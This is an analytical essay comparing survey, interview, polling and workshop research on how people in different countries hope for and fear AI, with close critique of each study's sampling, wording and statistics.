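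Claude users aren't typical Americans, and the questions differed in more than format, so we can't attribute the whole gap to prompting. But most Claude users presumably care about curing cancer. The words "for you" probably kept them from thinking of it unless someone in their family had cancer.

### Hope and fear in the same person

Anthropic claims that optimists and pessimists aren't separate groups. Its second analysis paired each of five benefits with a harm that comes from the same feature of AI. Claude recorded who discussed each benefit and harm, and whether they had seen it themselves or only expected it.

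| Benefit | Raised it | Had seen it | Harm | Raised it | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | 30% | Cognitive atrophy | 17% | 8% |
| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | Unreliability | 37% | 29% |
| Emotional support | 16% | 13% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% |
| Saving time | 50% | 37% | Illusory productivity | 18% | 17% |
| Economic empowerment | 28% | 19% | Economic displacement | 18% | 4% |

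In every pair, people who raised the benefit were more likely than others to raise the harm. The link was strongest for emotional support. Sixteen per cent raised the benefit, 12 per cent the harm and 22 per cent at least one, so about 6 per cent raised both ($16 + 12 - 22$). If the two were unrelated, about 2 per cent would have raised both ($0.16 \times 0.12 \approx 0.02$). The actual figure is about three times as high, as Anthropic says.

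Even in the most strongly linked pair, emotional support and dependence, most people who raised the benefit did not mention the matching harm. Six per cent of respondents valued emotional support and also worried about dependence, while 10 per cent valued the support without mentioning that worry. The link was weakest in the economic pair, with a correlation of 0.16 against an average of 0.25, and there the old view that people divide into winners and losers is partly true. Forty-seven per cent of entrepreneurs and other independent workers said AI had already made them better off, against 14 per cent of employees, while worry about displacement was spread fairly evenly across occupations.

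Some of the overlap may also come from how much people write. Someone who types three pages will mention more benefits and more harms than someone who types three lines, so almost any two topics will be correlated. A stricter test would compare matched pairs with mismatched ones, such as emotional support and unreliability. If the matched pairs were no more strongly correlated, the overlap would not show a special link between wanting and fearing the same thing.

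Besides the uneven links between topics, Anthropic has another good reply to the suspicion that its questions produced the pattern. People who valued emotional support from AI worried more about coming to depend on it, whereas one might expect enthusiasts who are asked about dangers to defend what they like or complain that somebody will take it away. One person could plausibly experience both the benefit and the harm that two participants described. A Ukrainian soldier credited "AI friends" with bringing him back to life in moments when death was close, and a South Korean described losing a real friend after confiding in Claude instead.

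The columns for what people had seen show the method's limits. Nearly everyone who complained about illusory productivity, meaning time saved on one task and lost on another, had experienced it. Only 4 per cent had seen anyone lose work or income to AI, and 14 per cent expected it. Anthropic notes that people have to speculate more about larger and slower harms. Human extinction is the extreme case because nobody can report it from experience. An interview built around people's own use of AI also gives them little reason to think of it.

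### What differed between regions

Unreliability, jobs and autonomy were the top concerns in virtually every region. Underneath that, there were some clear differences.

| Hope or concern | Region | In the region | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal transformation | East Asia | 19% | 14% |
| Financial independence | East Asia | 15% | 10% |
| Learning and growth | Central Asia | 14% | 8% |
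| Learning and growth | South Asia | 13% | 8% |
| Surveillance and privacy | Western Europe | 17% | 13% |
| Surveillance and privacy | East Asia | 7% | 13% |
| Governance | North America | 18% | 15% |
| Governance | East Asia | 12% | 15% |
| Cognitive atrophy | East Asia | 18% | 16% |

The wish to start a business with AI was strongest in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Middle East, and South and Central Asia. An entrepreneur in Uganda said that funding is very hard to get for people outside the United States or Britain, so building technology that works is the only way in. The wish for help managing life was strongest in North America and Oceania, where people had too much to keep track of and wanted relief. One American healthcare worker, for example, was caring for dying parents while working a demanding job.

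These differences may come from circumstances rather than values. The Ugandan entrepreneur might well have the American carer's hopes if their situations were reversed, and vice versa. East Asia's interest in financial independence looks more cultural, because people there often tied money to family duty. One Korean, for example, wanted it for their parents' retirement. But Anthropic based this on reading quotations, and a worker anywhere without a good pension system might say the same.

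The gap in concern about surveillance is too large to be due to chance. With about 15,000 respondents in Western Europe and 10,000 in East Asia, the margin of error on a difference of 10 percentage points would be less than 1 point if the samples were random, which they weren't. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so "East Asia" here probably means mostly Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and we can't learn much from the result about how people living under the Chinese government's surveillance feel. Anthropic lists zero thousand respondents for Central Asia, which suggests there were fewer than 500. Rachel Sim, of the news site Digit, reports 3,219 respondents in Britain, more than in all of sub-Saharan Africa.

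The East Asian pattern is still better evidence of a real difference than the African one. Respondents in Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia mentioned most kinds of concern less often. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18 per cent mentioned no concerns, against 8 per cent in North America. They may worry less, but they may also write less, be more polite to the interviewer or be typing in a second language. East Asian respondents mentioned surveillance and governance less often but cognitive atrophy and loss of meaning more often, whereas short or polite answers would have made all four less common.

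Anthropic interprets this as people in the West worrying about who controls AI, and people in East Asia worrying about what using it does to a person. This fits loosely with Ge and colleagues' finding that European Americans wanted control over AI and Chinese respondents wanted connection with it. A more mundane explanation is that European newspapers write a lot about privacy law, which would make surveillance come to mind more readily in Europe even if Koreans would reject it just as firmly when asked.

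Claude rated the overall sentiment of each interview from 1 to 7, and 67 per cent scored 5 or more, which Anthropic calls net positive. Anthropic's regional table of "AI sentiment" gives 24.2 per cent for sub-Saharan Africa and 35.6 per cent for Western Europe. These figures almost certainly count everyone who was not net positive, including people who were neutral, so a higher figure means less positive sentiment. The table's average is 33 per cent, which is what remains after the 67, and the chart beside it labels the same quantity as negative sentiment. On that reading, about 76 per cent were positive in sub-Saharan Africa and 64 per cent in Western Europe, which agrees with Anthropic's statement that no country fell below 60 per cent.

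Occupation may also explain some of these differences. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) compared people's fear of losing their jobs with their jobs' exposure to AI, measured as the share of a job's tasks for which people use Claude. For each 10-point increase in exposure, the share of people who felt threatened rose by 1.3 points. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned the threat three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. If Claude's users are mostly programmers in one region and mostly shopkeepers in another, their fears will differ for reasons that have little to do with where they live.

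### A company interviewing its own users

Anthropic sells the product its respondents were discussing, and it used that product to interview them and interpret their answers. It uses the responses for research and to improve its models and services. This doesn't make the results false, but the product's roles as topic, interviewer and interpreter could each bias them in the same direction.

People may have spoken more kindly about AI because Claude was interviewing them. After its test on 1,250 professionals, Anthropic acknowledged that knowing they were talking to an AI could have changed what people said. Some respondents in the larger study clearly felt they were addressing the product itself. The South Korean who lost a friend wrote, "I talked more with you", and went on to call this a stupid choice, so at least one person was willing to criticise Claude directly. Among the professionals,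 97.6 per cent rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7, but those ratings went to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

People also describe their own behaviour favourably. In the same test, 65 per cent said that AI mainly helped them with tasks, and 35 per cent that it mainly did tasks for them. In a separate sample of actual conversations with Claude, the figures were 47 and 49 per cent. The people and measures differed, so the gap doesn't show that anyone lied, but it is a reason not to take stated hopes entirely at face value.

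Claude had a great deal of discretion in coding the interviews. For the follow-up on economics, it inferred people's occupations and career stages from passing remarks. It also rated how their productivity had changed, on a scale where 1 meant less productive, 2 meant no change and 3 to 7 meant increasing gains. Because the scale had only one level for losses, it could not distinguish small losses from large ones. The average rating was 5.1, and 42 per cent of interviews gave no clear indication. Anthropic cautions that these inferences could be wrong and that surveys should ask about such things directly.

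Human coders aren't perfectly reliable either. The two who rated the students' answers for Guven and colleagues gave exactly the same score for specificity only 53 per cent of the time. Random mistakes would mostly make differences between regions harder to see, but mistakes that vary by language would create false differences. The best check would be to have native speakers code a few hundred interviews in each major language without seeing Claude's labels. Anthropic published the transcripts of its earlier test, so outsiders can at least have other coders label those, though the participants were mostly Western.

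Anthropic's article originally said, "Globally, 67% of people view AI positively". A day after publication, the company changed "people" to "interviewees" and "view AI positively" to "expressed net positive sentiment toward AI". The original wording overstated the finding, because the interviewees were Claude users and Claude had rated their sentiment.

### The Global Dialogues

CIP is a non-profit organisation, and its participants don't have to be customers of any particular company. It held seven rounds of the Global Dialogues for its 2025 index, one every other month, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises the results on how people use AI, how much they trust it and where they think it is going.

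In each round, participants answer a series of questions on one topic through an online platform that uses AI. On such platforms, a participant typically answers an open question in her own words, then reads some of other participants' answers and votes on them. Software estimates how she would have voted on the rest. This can separate salience from aversion in a way that interviews can't. If three people out of a thousand write that they fear an AI-designed plague, and nine hundred agree once they read it, the first number measures salience and the second measures aversion. CIP calls the process deliberation, but it involves much less deliberation than a mini-public, where people have days to hear evidence and argue.

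CIP's participants can't be "a representative sample of the globe", as CIP also calls them. In its own findings, 67 per cent said they used AI for emotional support at least once a month, whereas Microsoft estimates that fewer than one in five working-age people worldwide use AI at all. Even if that estimate is far too low, CIP's participants are people who are online and comfortable with AI. Hadfield's small effective sample sizes also suggest that the sample isn't representative.

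Fifty-five per cent of respondents trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them. Fifty-eight per cent trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives. That figure may reflect distrust of politicians more than trust in AI; if so, it should be highest where politicians are most corrupt. When CIP asked whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, 37 per cent agreed, so a fair number of people evidently trust chatbots more than their representatives without believing that AI would make better decisions for them.

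CIP's headline that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious overstates its data. Further down, CIP reports that 36.3 per cent have felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. People can have that feeling without believing the AI might be conscious, just as they can have it about a character in a film.

Participants were more pessimistic about jobs than about their communities. Fifty-five per cent thought AI would make good jobs scarcer, and 28 per cent thought it would make them easier to find. Yet 53 per cent expected AI to improve their community's wellbeing, while 23 per cent expected it to make it worse. At least some people must therefore have expected both fewer good jobs and a better community. In the eighth round, on how to share the wealth that AI creates, participants preferred guaranteed jobs to a guaranteed income, which may show part of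 what these people want if good jobs do become scarcer.

Respondents agreed most on questions about children. 80.7 per cent saw AI as a valuable educational tool for children, 87.4 per cent feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it, and 73.1 per cent supported discouraging such attachments. Respondents were more relaxed about adults, with 54 per cent finding AI companions acceptable for lonely people. Parents were more likely than others to use AI companions (54.5 per cent compared with 42.2 per cent) and were less strict about children using AI.

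Only about 3 per cent of Anthropic's respondents mentioned harm to children and other vulnerable groups, but nobody had asked them about children, and many may not be parents. A researcher who had only the interviews would have ranked this fear near the bottom, although it came top in the dialogues.

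## Ratings of ready-made scenarios and opinion polls

In some studies, participants have even less input than in the Global Dialogues, because researchers write all the futures and participants only rate them. These ratings can't measure salience, but they let researchers compare how two countries judge the same future, provided the researchers thought to include it.

### How micro-scenarios work

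A *micro-scenario* is a one-sentence statement about a possible AI future that participants rate on several scales. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 of them for *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, each completing the phrase "In 10 years, AI". They range from fairly ordinary scenarios, in which AI creates many jobs or writes the news, to ones in which it becomes conscious, considers humans a threat or destroys humanity. The team chose the topics with the help of an expert workshop and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory, which divides modern society into economy, law, science, politics, religion and education.

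Each participant sees 15 statements, picked at random, and answers the same four questions about each:

1. **Expectancy:** how likely is this within ten years?
2. **Risk:** how risky would it be for you personally?
3. **Benefit:** how useful would it be?
4. **Value:** how good or bad would it be overall?

Participants answer on six-point scales between opposites such as "useless" and "useful". The researchers convert the answers to scores from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral. They also asked about the risk to society, but dropped this question because the answers were so close to those on personal risk. That is surprising, since some people in Gallup's test interviews worried much more about others than about themselves. People who rate many statements quickly may not distinguish between the two.

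The average scores place each statement on a map, with risk on one axis and benefit on the other. For example, German and Chinese participants both rated the benefit of AI that prevents crimes at about +41, but the Germans rated its risk at +50 and the Chinese at −11. The statement therefore falls among the useful but dangerous futures on the German map and the useful and safe ones on the Chinese map.

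The method comes from 1970s research on how ordinary people judge the risks of technologies. Psychologists have often found since then that people see less benefit in things they consider risky, and Brauner and colleagues found this too. In Anthropic's interviews, by contrast, people who raised a benefit were more likely to raise the matching harm. Both findings can be true, because an interview records which subjects a person thinks about, whereas ratings of risk and benefit may mostly record whether she likes the idea.

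### Seventy-one futures in Germany and China

The researchers recruited 52 people from Germany and 60 from China through their own social networks. A Chinese graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and family. Most participants had a degree, and the median ages were 25 and 28.

The Chinese participants gave the futures an average value of +20, and the Germans −12. The Chinese also saw more benefit (+22 against +7) and less risk (+4 against +18). The two groups didn't differ significantly in how likely they thought the futures were. These are the statements with the largest and smallest gaps in value:

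| In ten years, AI … | China | Germany | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| knows my secrets | +16.7 | −100.0 | 116.7 |
| decides about our death | +6.7 | −83.3 | 90.0 |
| becomes part of the human body | +50.0 | −33.3 | 83.3 |
| administers justice in legal matters | +28.6 | −54.5 | 83.1 |
| prefers certain groups of people | +20.8 | −55.6 | 76.4 |
| is misused by criminals | −50.0 | −46.7 | 3.3 |
| acts according to moral concepts | +6.7 | +3.7 | 3.0 |
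| controls what and how we learn | +11.1 | +8.3 | 2.8 |
| improves the security of people | +35.7 | +33.3 | 2.4 |

Several of the widest gaps concern AI with authority over people. Besides AI in the courts, the Germans strongly disliked AI in leadership positions at work (−67), while the Chinese were neutral about it (+3). The Chinese rated 61 of the 71 futures higher than the Germans did. The clearest exceptions were AI that explains its decisions (Germans +75, Chinese +33) and AI with its own consciousness, which the Germans liked and the Chinese slightly disliked.

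The Chinese participants gave 14 futures a negative value, and the Germans did the same for 12 of them. AI that supervises people's private lives was among the three futures the Chinese liked least, although they were neutral about AI that supervises behaviour in public.

However, these figures for single statements are very imprecise. Each statement got only about ten answers per country, so the gap between the countries on any one statement has a margin of error of around 45 points. Eleven of the 71 gaps differ from the average gap of 32 points by more than 45 points, when chance alone would produce three or four. Some of the differences between statements are therefore probably real, but we can't be confident which ones.

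Wording may explain some of the other results. The Chinese participants' approval of AI that "prefers certain groups of people" is odd if they took the phrase to mean discrimination, but they may have pictured a system that gives priority to people in need.

A few results are hard to believe. Of all 71 futures, the Germans rated AI that increases social justice as the riskiest (+83). They rated the risk of AI that destroys humanity at −21, on the safe side of neutral. The Chinese gave humanity's destruction a value of −5, apparently considering it only slightly worse than neutral, though I doubt this reflects how most of them would feel about dying.

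One explanation is that people didn't take the idea seriously. The Germans considered it one of the least likely futures on the list, and someone who finds a statement absurd may rate it carelessly or answer as if the question were about its likelihood. Participants also had little time to picture what they were rating. They gave five ratings for each of 15 statements, and the median time for the whole survey was 9.6 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds per rating. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that the method captures quick impressions, and they advise caution about individual statements. Ratings may therefore be a poor measure of aversion, because a low score for a catastrophe can mean that people hardly thought about it.

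The overall difference between the groups is more reliable, because it rests on more than 1,200 ratings for each question. But it only describes the 112 people who took part. A graduate student's friends and relatives don't represent China, and some of the participants from China may live in Germany. Most of the Chinese participants were women, while most of the Germans were men. The groups also didn't differ significantly on a standard questionnaire about general attitudes to AI. Asking about concrete futures may reveal disagreements that general questions miss, but a larger study would have to confirm that.

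### How the two groups weighed risk against benefit

Brauner and colleagues used regression to estimate how a statement's risk and benefit predict its value. Leaving out a small interaction term, and with all scores running from −100 to +100, their results are:

$$\text{Germany: value} = -10 - 0.34 \times \text{risk} + 0.72 \times \text{benefit}$$

$$\text{China: value} = +10 - 0.46 \times \text{risk} + 0.48 \times \text{benefit}$$

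For a future that scores +50 on both risk and benefit, the equations predict a value of about +9 in Germany and +11 in China, so the groups would hardly differ. For a future that is neutral on both, they predict −10 in Germany and +10 in China.

The researchers conclude that the Germans cared about benefits roughly twice as much as risks, while the Chinese weighed the two about equally. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The two groups' weights on benefit differ by 0.23, which is within the margin of error of about 0.25 implied by the standard errors, and the difference between their weights on risk is also within its margin. When the researchers compared people instead of statements, the correlation between benefit and value was 0.73 in both groups. And if people first decide whether they like a future and then choose their ratings of risk and benefit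 to fit, the equations don't show how they weigh risks against benefits.

The 20-point difference between the constants is much more secure. With the Germans' average risk and benefit, the Chinese equation predicts a value of +5, but the Germans' actual average was −12. So more than half of the 32-point gap would remain even if the two groups saw the same risks and benefits. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in the Chinese government may explain some of this, though they didn't measure that trust. A habit of choosing the favourable end of a scale could also explain some of it.

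### Fear of AI in six jobs

Dong and colleagues asked fewer questions of far more people, 500 in each of 20 countries. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist.

Their model compares what people think a job requires with what they think AI could offer, on eight traits: warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative. For each person, the researchers counted the traits on which AI met or exceeded the requirement. For example, if someone thinks that a good judge needs to score 95 for fairness and 40 for warmth, and that AI could reach 70 and 45, only warmth adds to the count. The model predicts that people with higher counts will be less afraid.

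The prediction held, but for individuals the effect was tiny. Each extra match went with about one point less fear, and the number of matches explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in people's answers. It explained 40 per cent when the researchers compared average fears of each job in each country, since averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. That is a good result for a simple model, but the figure fell to 15 per cent once the researchers allowed for some jobs being more frightening than others nearly everywhere. Requirements alone explained about 28 per cent, while beliefs about AI's potential alone explained almost nothing. People's fears therefore seem to depend more on what they demand of a good judge or doctor than on how capable they think AI could become.

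Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64 points, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53. To see whether such differences could be due to chance, the researchers built 20 artificial countries, each from 500 answers drawn at random from the whole pool. The real countries varied far more than the artificial ones. Even so, the typical country was only about 4 to 6 points from the average, depending on the job.

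Countries also largely agreed on which jobs they most and least feared AI doing. AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17 of the 20 countries. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20, including China, where the small group Brauner surveyed approved of AI in the courts. The two findings about China are compatible, because people there could fear AI judges more than AI journalists and still not fear them much.

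The model predicted the wrong direction in China, Japan and Turkey, which were also the three countries with the least fear. Dong and colleagues give these exceptions little weight, since a few are likely among 20 countries, but if they had fallen at random, the chance of hitting exactly the three least fearful countries would have been 1 in 1,140. Perhaps people compare AI with a human professional only when the idea of replacing one already worries them. The model also underestimated fear of AI judges in most countries, so something besides the eight traits must make people uneasy about being judged by a machine.

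### Making people choose

When people rate scenarios, they can give top marks to curing cancer, preventing unemployment and stopping a machine takeover without saying which matters most. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) made people choose what mattered most.

The researchers collected the hopes and fears that people on Time magazine's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI had expressed in interviews. They reworded these as actions, such as developing AI to help preserve natural environments, and kept 20 hopes and 20 fears. Participants imagined looking back from ten years in the future and said what they wished "we spent the money on". Each participant saw ten random pairs of statements and chose one from each pair, with the option to skip. The researchers then ranked all 40 statements by how often people chose them.

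A pair could contain two hopes, two fears or one of each. If every pair was equally likely, about half the choices were between pursuing a hope and preventing a fear ($400/780$). With 330 participants, each statement came up about 165 times, which is enough for a rough ranking. The researchers also included a proposal to stop AI from turning all humans into pineapples overnight, to catch participants who weren't reading.

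This method would suit comparisons between countries. A person who would give everything a high score still has to choose one item from each pair, so differences in how people use rating scales matter much less. So far, Moreira and colleagues have applied it only to Americans. Their sample came from Prolific and matched the American population on age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning.

The ranking also may not show which outcomes people would mind most. Someone might choose cancer research over preventing a machine takeover because she thinks a takeover is impossible, or because she doubts that money would help, even if she would mind a takeover more than cancer. The researchers could reduce this problem by asking people to assume that whichever project they chose would succeed. A ranking can't show how bad people think each outcome is either, because one has to come last even on a list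 of 20 disasters.

The choices also reflect what famous people in AI talk about, because participants had to read the views of at least five of them before they reached the pairs. Participants wrote down their own hopes and fears before that, so those answers are better evidence of what comes to the public's mind unprompted. Lost jobs came up most often, followed by better social services, especially medicine. The views of influential people under 38 were closest to the public's ranking, and those of older influential people were furthest from it.

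### What the repeated polls show

Opinion polls ask much simpler questions, but they cover more countries and repeat the questions every year. The polling company Ipsos has run the best-known series on AI since 2022. According to Stanford HAI, the 2025 round covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, 52 per cent of them said that products and services using AI made them excited, and 53 per cent said nervous. The two feelings were still almost equally common in the 2026 round. Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely than average to be excited and to see more benefits than drawbacks.

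Small changes in the worldwide averages mean little, partly because the list of countries changes. If 30 countries average 52 per cent and two enthusiastic ones join at 80 per cent, the average rises to almost 54 per cent although nobody has changed their mind. Stanford HAI reports a 2-point rise in nervousness for 2025, which is about as much as new countries could produce. To measure a trend, researchers should compare only the countries that took part in both years.

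The differences between countries are larger and more consistent. In general, people in poorer countries are more optimistic about AI than people in richer ones. In a 2021 survey summarised by Brauner and colleagues, Kelley and colleagues asked more than 10,000 people in eight countries how they felt about AI. Worry was the main response in the United States, Canada and Australia, while excitement dominated in India, Brazil and Nigeria. People in South Korea, a rich country, instead mostly stressed how useful AI would be. Anthropic's interviews produced a similar pattern.

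This gap in optimism doesn't mean that people in poorer countries are less afraid. India was among the most excited countries in Kelley's survey and among the most fearful in the survey by Dong and colleagues. One survey covered AI in general and the other covered AI taking over sensitive jobs, but the same person can be excited about a free AI tutor for her children and dread an AI judge. Similarly, in a 2022 comparison by Sindermann and colleagues, Chinese participants were more accepting of AI than Germans, but the two groups didn't differ in how much they feared it.

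Fear of AI doesn't seem to follow national income. Dong and colleagues found no significant correlation between a country's gross domestic product and its fear of AI in any of the six jobs, and the three most fearful countries include India and the United States. But with only 20 countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 to reach significance, so they could have missed a moderate link. They also cite a 2020 report in which 47 per cent of North Americans worried about harmful AI, against 25 per cent of Southeast Asians and 11 per cent of East Asians. Income can't explain why Southeast Asians worried more than East Asians, since Southeast Asia is on the whole poorer.

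### Why poorer countries might be more optimistic

Ipsos suggests that excitement about AI depends on economic outlook. This is plausible, since people who expect the economy to grow may expect a new technology to bring them a better job or cheaper medical care, while people who expect decline may see it as a threat to what they already have. But a comparison of national averages can't establish this, because people who are optimistic about the economy may be optimistic about everything. The evidence would be stronger if people whose prospects had recently improved became more excited about AI than neighbours whose prospects hadn't.

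Alternatively, the gap may have more to do with who lives in each country, and who answers surveys there, than with national attitudes. In a 20-country survey by Wang (2025), which Brauner and colleagues discuss, differences in people's views of AI came mainly from age, sex and education. Men, younger people and the more educated were more positive. Poorer countries have younger populations, so they would be more optimistic on average even if people of the same age felt the same everywhere. Online panels probably exaggerate this effect, because their members in poorer countries tend to be young and educated. If the gap mostly disappears when researchers compare people of the same age and education across countries, it wasn't about culture.

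Politics could matter in at least two ways, one of which is through the media. In China, where state-controlled media present AI favourably, Cui and Wu (2019) found that people who used the media more saw more benefits in AI but no less risk. This would fit a country where people are both enthusiastic about AI and afraid of it. The other is self-censorship, as people may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

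The third is trust. Brauner and colleagues cite several studies in which people who trusted their government were more positive about AI, presumably because they expected the government to keep it under control. But distrust could also make people more positive about AI. Someone who thinks her country's judges take bribes might welcome a machine in their place, and most participants in the Global Dialogues trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives. A survey could separate these effects by asking how people feel about AI that officials supervise and about AI that replaces officials. People should prefer the first if they trust their government and the second if they don't.

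There is still little evidence that political systems explain the gap. Dong and colleagues found no significant link between fear of AI and the rule of law, which tends to be weaker in authoritarian countries. They also found no significant link with any cultural measure they tried, including individualism and religiosity. These results are about fear, though, and the polls mostly measure excitement.

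The German-Chinese gap may not be specific to AI. Brauner and colleagues review earlier studies in which Germans were less accepting than Chinese people of several other technologies, including facial recognition and smart homes.

Researchers could try to separate the effects of culture and politics by surveying people who have moved between countries. Chinese students in Germany grew up with Chinese schooling and family life, but they can read German newspapers and have less reason to worry about what officials think of their answers. If they rated the 71 futures as favourably as similar students in China, propaganda and self-censorship would look like poor explanations for the difference between the countries, whereas ratings closer to the Germans' would make culture look like a poor explanation. People who choose to study abroad aren't typical, so the researchers would also need to question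 some of them before they leave.

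## Workshops, stories and invented worlds

People who rated Brauner and colleagues' 71 futures could not add their own and were not asked for their reasons. Workshops and storytelling exercises let participants suggest futures and explain their views. A group discussing AI in schools may think of people a questionnaire would have missed, as one Nigerian group did when it listed booksellers among those AI might harm. Participants also have to explain themselves to one another, so researchers can find out whether people who express the same wish have the same thing in mind. Like mini-publics, these methods can't show how common a view is, and the organisers have many chances to influence the participants.

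### How the Global AI Dialogues worked

The Global AI Dialogues are separate from the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues. Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues ran the first workshops in July and August 2024, with 30 people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany, and describe them in *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (2025). The workshops were about generative AI, which produces text, pictures, sound and video. The organisers advertised through universities and other channels, then chose volunteers so that each table had a mix of genders, ages and levels of knowledge about AI. At least 54 of the 76 participants had a university degree.

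After some short introductory talks, tables of four to seven people worked through a series of exercises with a facilitator:

1. **Trying the tools.** The group used a chatbot and an image generator to make a greeting card that introduced their city to participants in other countries.
2. **Choosing a subject.** The facilitator presented local news stories, favourable and unfavourable, about AI in education, public services and the arts. The group picked one of the three and received a "what if" question, such as what would happen if personal AI learning companions became standard in education.
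3. **Mapping consequences.** Members wrote the direct consequences on sticky notes in a ring around the question, then the consequences of those in the next ring, and so on for up to four rings. When ideas ran out, the facilitator handed round cards with questions about known risks.
4. **Assessing risks and benefits.** Each member voted for the three or four consequences most worth discussing. The group then placed these on a chart by likelihood and severity, and wrote down why.
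5. **Mapping stakeholders.** The group agreed on an aim and filled in a diagram of who would benefit, who was responsible, who might help, who might stand in the way, and who might lose out. It is based on a scheme the literary theorist Algirdas Greimas devised for analysing plots.
6. **Describing a shared vision and the measures to reach it.** The group imagined a future in which it had achieved its aim, and reasoned backwards to the laws, inventions, public campaigns or accidents that could have led there.

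Participants also answered questionnaires on their own at three points in the day, so readers can compare individual opinions with what the groups at each table wrote down. The Japanese workshop lasted three and a half hours instead of six, but the exercises were only 35 minutes shorter. Most of the other cuts were to lunch, breaks and administration.

### What people in the three countries wanted

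Ten of the 14 groups chose education, including all five in Nigeria. Two German groups and one Japanese group chose public services, and one German group chose the arts. Every group wanted AI to make something valuable easier to get.

The Nigerian groups hoped that AI would help students and teachers get better results from a school system with serious limitations. The Japanese and German groups wanted lessons that adapt to each learner's pace and interests, and the Japanese thought this might also lighten teachers' workload. For public services, the Japanese and German groups imagined AI helping people find information and file requests. The Japanese group wanted services to suit a wider range of people, while the Germans speculated that decisions would eventually become less biased. The German arts group wanted people without training or money to be able to make and enjoy art, so that it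 no longer belonged to an elite.

Hohendanner and colleagues also sorted the groups' worksheets into conditions that AI would have to meet before it was worth having. The table shows how many groups raised the main ones:

| Condition | Nigeria (5 groups) | Japan (4 groups) | Germany (5 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can get and use it | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| People learn to use it thoughtfully | 4 | 2 | 3 |
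| It is safe and reliable | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| It protects privacy | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Institutions oversee it | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| People know what it is good for | 5 | 0 | 0 |

People in the three countries had different problems in mind when they discussed access to AI. Nigerians talked about the price of the tools, poor internet connections and teachers who didn't know how to use AI. The Japanese worried more about a gap opening between people who could use AI and people who couldn't, such as the elderly. Cheaper mobile data would help in Nigeria but do little for a Japanese pensioner who has a good connection and doesn't know how to use AI. A questionnaire that asked whether AI should be accessible to everyone would probably have found that the three countries agreed, and missed these differences.

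The last row of the table probably reflects exposure more than values. Only 54 per cent of the Nigerian participants had heard of generative AI in the news, compared with 96 per cent of the Japanese, which would explain why Nigerian groups wanted to tell more people about it. The row on oversight depends heavily on the researchers' categories. No German group raised oversight as a condition, but when discussing measures, the Germans talked about government regulation more than anyone else.

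Participants in all three countries wanted more teaching about AI, public discussion, better infrastructure and some regulation. The Germans leaned towards binding laws, while the Japanese preferred common guidelines that wouldn't stifle innovation. One Nigerian group wanted the government to develop the country's own AI tools, which would be easier to regulate and might prevent data leaks and misinformation. Researchers can easily miss an answer like this when they write the options themselves, because they usually list "regulation" and "innovation" as alternatives.

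When the questionnaires asked which institutions people would trust most to make AI safe, 72 per cent of Nigerians included the companies that develop it, making companies their most common choice. Germans and Japanese most often chose an international safety institute run by experts. Ninety-three per cent of the Nigerians trusted their own government very little or not at all, which may have made companies look better by comparison. But 52 per cent also included the government in their answer, so some evidently picked the institution they thought should be responsible for making AI safe.

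### How the format may have shaped the answers

All 14 groups included generative AI in their ideal future, although the organisers had told them they could leave it out. The organisers had added that instruction after an earlier trial in which all 40 participants, who were German students, imagined a future with AI. Hohendanner and colleagues consider the groups' choice noteworthy, but each group had made greeting cards with AI and then spent hours on a question that assumed AI was already in place. A better test would give half the tables a question that doesn't mention AI, such as what a good school would look like in twenty years, and count how many of them bring it up.

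The Nigerian participants' choice of education as a subject has a similar problem. The organisers recruited through universities in all three countries, and 19 of the 30 Nigerians were under 35. Such participants may well choose education because they are students or recently were. Hohendanner and colleagues suggest instead that they chose it because Nigerian media coverage of generative AI focuses on education. Both explanations could be true, and under either one the choice is weak evidence of what Nigerians in general care about.

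The news stories also differed. The German one about the arts described a tool that lets artists sabotage image generators that use their work. The Nigerian one featured a music producer who had made an album in three days for about $500, though it also mentioned threats to writers and actors. When participants later rated how much AI in the arts would benefit society, the Germans gave it 3.2 out of 5 and the Nigerians 3.7. With so few people, this gap could easily be due to chance, but even a larger one could have come from the stories rather than from differences between the countries. Gallup's local examples of AI tools have the same drawback, and organisers could reduce it by adding one story that is the same everywhere.

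Facilitators can steer a group too. Here they had two hours of training and a written guide, and were told to stay out of the argument. They also had to record why people held their views, because groups tend to record only what they decided. The researchers found no sign that anyone had dominated a table, but most of their evidence came from the facilitators, who are unlikely to notice their own influence. An outside observer at a few tables would be a better check.

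Dissent is harder to preserve. The voting preserved it reasonably well, because any consequence with even one vote went forward to the next step. But then each group had to agree on a single aim, and the diagram had a box for whoever might stand in its way. Eight of the 14 groups filled that box with people who were averse to AI or uninterested in it. Some Japanese groups named teachers with conservative attitudes who might fear for their jobs, so people with an objection to the vision were recorded as obstacles to it.

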